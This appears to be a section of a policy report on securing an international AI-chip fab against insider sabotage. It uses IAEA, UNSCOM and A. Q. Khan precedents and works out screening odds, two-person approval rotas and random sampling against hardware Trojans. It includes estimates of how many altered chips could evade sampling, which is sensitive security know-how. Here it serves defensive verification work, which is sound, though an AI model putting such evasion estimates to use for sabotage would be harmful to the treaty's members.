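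Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a diplomat who said that Iran had removed every French and German inspector from the IAEA's team, which already had no Americans or Britons. Iran had used its right to refuse individual inspectors to exclude whole nationalities. Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, was still protesting two months later.

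Iran later closed entire sites to the agency. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors haven't returned to the facilities that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The fab's host could similarly keep out the fab's foreign staff by refusing them visas. OPCW members must issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, and the host should commit to doing the same for the fab's employees.

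A veto over permanent staff would be more disruptive than a veto over visiting inspectors. IAEA and OPCW inspectors don't operate the plants they visit, and another inspector can usually take over. At the fab, a veto might remove an engineer who had been trained there for 18 months.

Each additional veto also shrinks the pool of eligible candidates. Suppose ten member states could each refuse any candidate, and each independently refused one in twenty. Only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of candidates would pass, so the fab would have to find about 164 suitable engineers to fill 98 jobs. If only the two main blocs had a veto, it would need 109. Limiting vetoes to the most sensitive jobs would reduce the number further, because a refused engineer could still work elsewhere in the fab.

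### Loyalty checks at the United Nations

In the early 1950s a grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American UN employees about links to communism. After consulting a commission of jurists, the UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie, dismissed some who refused to answer. A State Department *Circular airgram* of February 1953 welcomed the commission's report as the first impartial statement that the secretary-general should remove Americans engaged in subversion against their own country.

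By then President Truman had ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to work there. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), the US government investigated them and sent information about them to the secretary-general. Sympathy with certain political groups could count as evidence of disloyalty.

In 1953 the UN's staff tribunal ruled in favor of 11 of the dismissed employees and awarded them about $180,000. Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, removed the FBI agents working in the UN building. But the checks continued for three decades and spread to other bodies, including the World Health Organization.

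David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work there, eventually sued. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit, an American appeals court, held that the order violated the constitutional protection of free speech and association. The district court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reached the same conclusion in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986). *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 2017) reports that the district court also issued an injunction against the government.

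The American checks tested whether employees were loyal to the United States. That test would not suit a joint fab, because the other members would worry about Americans who were too loyal to their own country. The fab should do its own screening for specific facts, such as undeclared payments or current work for an intelligence service. Candidates should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

### Spying through UNSCOM

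The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching Iraq for banned weapons in 1991. It relied heavily on governments to lend it experts, pay their salaries and supply intelligence. Iraq accused the American inspectors of spying and temporarily expelled them in 1997.

The accusation had some basis. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. According to the Washington Post, US intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

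The Security Council replaced it a year later with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees bound by Article 100. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq admitted UNMOVIC in November 2002, but only under threat of war.

The fab could adopt both changes. It should also apply them to equipment, since the Post's account concerned hidden devices as well as people. If a member state donated a camera system or a network switch, another bloc's engineers should be free to take it apart.

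### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany owned together. The Dutch authorities had cleared Khan only for less sensitive work, but in 1974 he spent 16 days at the plant in Almelo, helping to translate German documents about a more advanced centrifuge.

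Frits Veerman, who shared an office with Khan, became suspicious and warned his managers. Veerman later lost his job. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers. He used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't properly received the summons.

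Supplier countries tightened their export controls on centrifuge equipment in 1984. In 2004, after Khan's sales became public, the Security Council required all states to control such exports. These controls made it harder to buy parts for a copied design, but they couldn't recover the drawings.

A stolen 130 nm recipe would matter far less than the centrifuge designs Khan stole, but a saboteur could use the same methods. Khan got in through a contractor, and a temporary task gave him access beyond his clearance. The fab should therefore check permissions each time someone opens a file or enters a room, and apply the same rules to translators and repair firms. Khan's country, Pakistan, was outside the Urenco partnership, so the fab can't assume that citizens of uninvolved countries are neutral.

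### How much screening can achieve

Aarne and Petrie want background checks to look for connections to intelligence agencies and other likely attackers. Governments know the most about such connections but may not disclose them. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister during the Khan affair, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him.

About 60 of the fab's 229 employees would have jobs that let them alter a chip or hide an alteration. Suppose each candidate for these jobs has a 2% chance of secretly working for a government, and screening catches half of the spies but flags 5% of honest people. Among 60 candidates, screening would flag, on average, about three honest people and 0.6 spies. If the fab replaced everyone it flagged with others who had passed the same screening, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one of the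 60 was a spy.

These percentages are guesses, but even if screening caught nine spies out of ten, the chance of employing one would be about 12%. The fab therefore has to plan on having a disloyal employee.

### Which jobs could alter a chip

| Work | What a disloyal employee could affect | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mask data and device models | Every chip made with the mask | 6 |
| Process integration | Every chip made with the recipe | 8 |
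| Implantation | Whole wafers or lots | 3 |
| Electrical test and key loading | Individual chips and their keys | 13 |
| Information security and factory software | Designs, settings and records | 15 |
| Yield, measurement and reliability | Evidence of a fault | 15 |

Another 42 people maintain the machines, and some would have to open them to do so. They need supervision, but most of the machines allow only crude sabotage. Most operators move wafers and start approved programs, so ordinary access controls are probably enough for them.

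An employee who can change a mask has the most power but is also the most likely to be caught, because the change stays on the mask for inspectors to find. An employee who loads keys could target a single chip and leave nothing visible in the silicon. Mask data therefore needs the most careful checking beforehand, and key loading needs close supervision as it happens.

### A sample rota and approvals

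Aarne and Petrie propose security cameras and at least one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. States accepted something similar from 1988 to 2001, when American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside one of each other's missile factories and monitored what came out of the gates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that states have tolerated inspectors close to sensitive information, and that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Unlike the missile inspectors, who watched from outside the production line, the fab's observers would need to see inside it.

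The rota below has three groups of staff, from bloc A, bloc B and states outside both blocs. It concentrates the most sensitive work in the weekday day shift.

| Work | Weekday day shift | Evenings, nights and weekends | Staff from A, B and third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask data | One engineer from each group | Closed | 2, 2, 2 |
| Recipe changes | One process engineer from each group | No changes outside approved limits | 3, 3, 2 |
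| Shift engineering | One engineer from each bloc | One engineer from each bloc | 5, 5, 0 |
| Machine repairs | Pairs from different groups | Pairs from different groups | 17, 17, 8 |
| Test and key loading | One tester from each bloc and a third-state supervisor | Closed | 5, 5, 3 |
| Observers | One from each bloc | One from each bloc | 5, 5, 0 |

The fab can close the test area at night because the testing fits within daytime hours. Ten million chips a year is about 830,000 a month. If each test takes two seconds and the tester handles four chips at a time, testing takes about 116 of the roughly 170 daytime working hours in a month. The fab should draw the pairs of staff at random shortly before each shift, so that two accomplices can't arrange to work together on a particular day.

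The people on duty would then need one another's approval to make a change.

| Action | Who proposes it | Who checks it | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to the mask maker | Mask engineer from one bloc | Mask engineer from the other, who regenerates the file on a separate computer and compares hashes | Third-state mask engineer |
| Changing the recipe beyond approved limits | Process engineer from one bloc | Process engineer from the other, who measures trial wafers on that bloc's instruments | Third-state process engineer |
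| Adjusting the recipe within the limits | Either shift engineer | The other shift engineer, before the shift ends | Nobody |
| Changing the test program | Tester from one bloc | Tester from the other, who runs it on known good and faulty chips | Third-state test supervisor |
| Loading signing keys | Third-state test supervisor | Testers from both blocs, who compare the number of keys with the number of chips | Both testers together |

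Aarne and Petrie propose enforcing the rules in the machines, which would need authorization from the international body before they could make a different design. On a 130 nm line, the type of lock would depend on the machine. A scanner can reject any mask or exposure program that isn't on a signed list, and a tester can reject an unsigned test program. An etcher can't detect which chip is on the wafer, so its lock can only prevent changes to its settings. The factory-software team would have to maintain the locks, which makes it as sensitive as the mask team.

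Each bloc could abuse these approvals to stop production. A bloc that refuses approval should therefore give a technical reason within, say, five working days, after which a standing panel decides. The reserve of finished chips would keep deliveries going in the meantime.

### Testing a random sample

The people who test the chips should not be the people who made them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the international body, several member states or both do the testing, with each chip assigned to a facility at random. If a saboteur had an accomplice in one of three facilities, a single altered chip would have a one-in-three chance of being sent there, but the chance of ten altered chips all being sent there would be only about one in 59,000.

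Routine electrical tests could easily miss a Trojan, so a small random sample of finished devices would get much closer scrutiny. If a saboteur alters *n* chips and inspectors examine a share *p* of all chips, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie's footnote describes its formula as the chance that no altered chip is in the sample, but the formula gives the chance that at least one is, as their example shows.

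| Altered chips | Sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling one chip in 1,000 therefore works reasonably well against a large batch but hardly at all against ten chips. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten would require sampling 26% of the fab's output. That is not feasible if the examination destroys the chip, as electron-microscope imaging does.

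The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips drops from 63% to 39%. But small attacks become risky when the saboteur repeats them. If someone altered ten chips a month for ten years, inspectors would have a 70% chance of sampling at least one.

Ten altered chips could be enough for some attacks, and Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require only one compromised device. They propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a saboteur can't choose where the altered ones go.

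The protection is weaker for larger customers. Suppose the fab has made ten million chips and the target data centre receives 10,000. To have an even chance of getting an altered chip into that data centre, a saboteur would have to alter about 690, and sampling one in 1,000 would have a 50% chance of catching at least one of them. If the data centre receives 200,000 chips, the saboteur would need to alter only about 34 for an even chance, and the same sampling rate would have only a 3% chance of catching any. The biggest AI clusters would therefore need a larger sample or additional defences.

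Both methods need random numbers that nobody can rig. Each bloc could choose a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the number after the chips are finished. Software that all sides have checked would combine the numbers and use the result to select the chips. The selection would be unpredictable as long as at least one bloc chose its number honestly and kept it secret. A bloc that refused to reveal its number would have to repeat the draw under supervision.

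### The cost in speed and morale

Ten observers, at an illustrative $150,000 each, would cost $1.5 million a year, or 15 cents a chip at ten million chips a year. Delay would be more expensive. If engineers made 40 successive recipe changes during a trial run, and each change had to wait a day for approval, a run planned for two and a half months would take almost four.

The fab could avoid most of this delay by applying the full rules only when it starts making chips for use. During trial runs, engineers could change settings freely as long as the machines recorded everything. All three groups would then review the final recipe, inspect the machines again and lock the settings. Early wafers would go to the laboratory or the shredder, so sabotage that affected only those wafers would not reach any chip in use.

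Constant supervision could also drive good engineers away. Applying the same rules to every nationality and to the director would help. Staff should also know that a second signature is routine and doesn't imply suspicion. Banks and nuclear forces have long required two people for certain tasks, and their employees generally accept this as part of the job.

Over time, pairs who approve work together may start to sign without checking it. Managers could plant a harmless error in about one approval in fifty and record how often the second person notices. Aarne and Petrie would also invite outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process and reward them for succeeding. A fab that did this before its first delivery would learn more about its weaknesses than it could from background checks.

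### Whether mixed staffing lets spies in

A serious objection to a mixed workforce is that it would give every member's intelligence service a chance to place someone inside the fab. In 1985 a US Senate committee reported an estimate that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, and UNSCOM's experience shows that the problem wasn't limited to one side.

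How much a spy could gain depends on what the fab keeps secret. If the chip's design is public and the process is an ordinary 130 nm one, a spy would find little worth stealing except signing keys and knowledge of undiscovered flaws. Having each chip generate its own keys internally would remove the first target. Aarne and Petrie would let independent researchers test randomly selected devices, so an insider would be less likely to be the only person who knew about a flaw.

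Sabotage would still be attractive with mixed staffing, but hiring from only one country would not make the fab safer. That country's intelligence service could influence all the staff, with no one from a rival country there to object. Mixed staffing gives more intelligence services access to the fab but makes it harder for any of them to act alone.

The organization could instead hire only citizens of third states. Baker and colleagues suggest a related compromise for interviewing AI workers, in which a national verification office employs people from third countries. They also think states may trust a third party more, though it could take longer to set up and would lack access to the major powers' intelligence. Hiring only third-state citizens would rule out many of the most experienced fab engineers, and Khan's case shows that outsiders are not necessarily harmless. Each bloc would probably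 still want its own people to check the masks.

The approvals would fail if one intelligence service recruited an employee in every group. A service would target particular people, for example by using a mask engineer's debts or relatives to put pressure on them, and there are only six mask engineers. Each person has about a 1% chance of being a spy after the screening described earlier, so the risk would be one in a million if three approvers were chosen at random, but targeting makes it higher.

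Colleagues may notice such pressure before any machine detects it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, including for checking claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues are less certain, because success depends heavily on the number and loyalty of any accomplices.

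OPCW inspectors can interview a plant's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The fab should let each employee speak to investigators from another bloc with no one from the employee's own government present. It should also guarantee the pay of anyone who reports a suspicion in good faith, and offer to move their family to another country if necessary.
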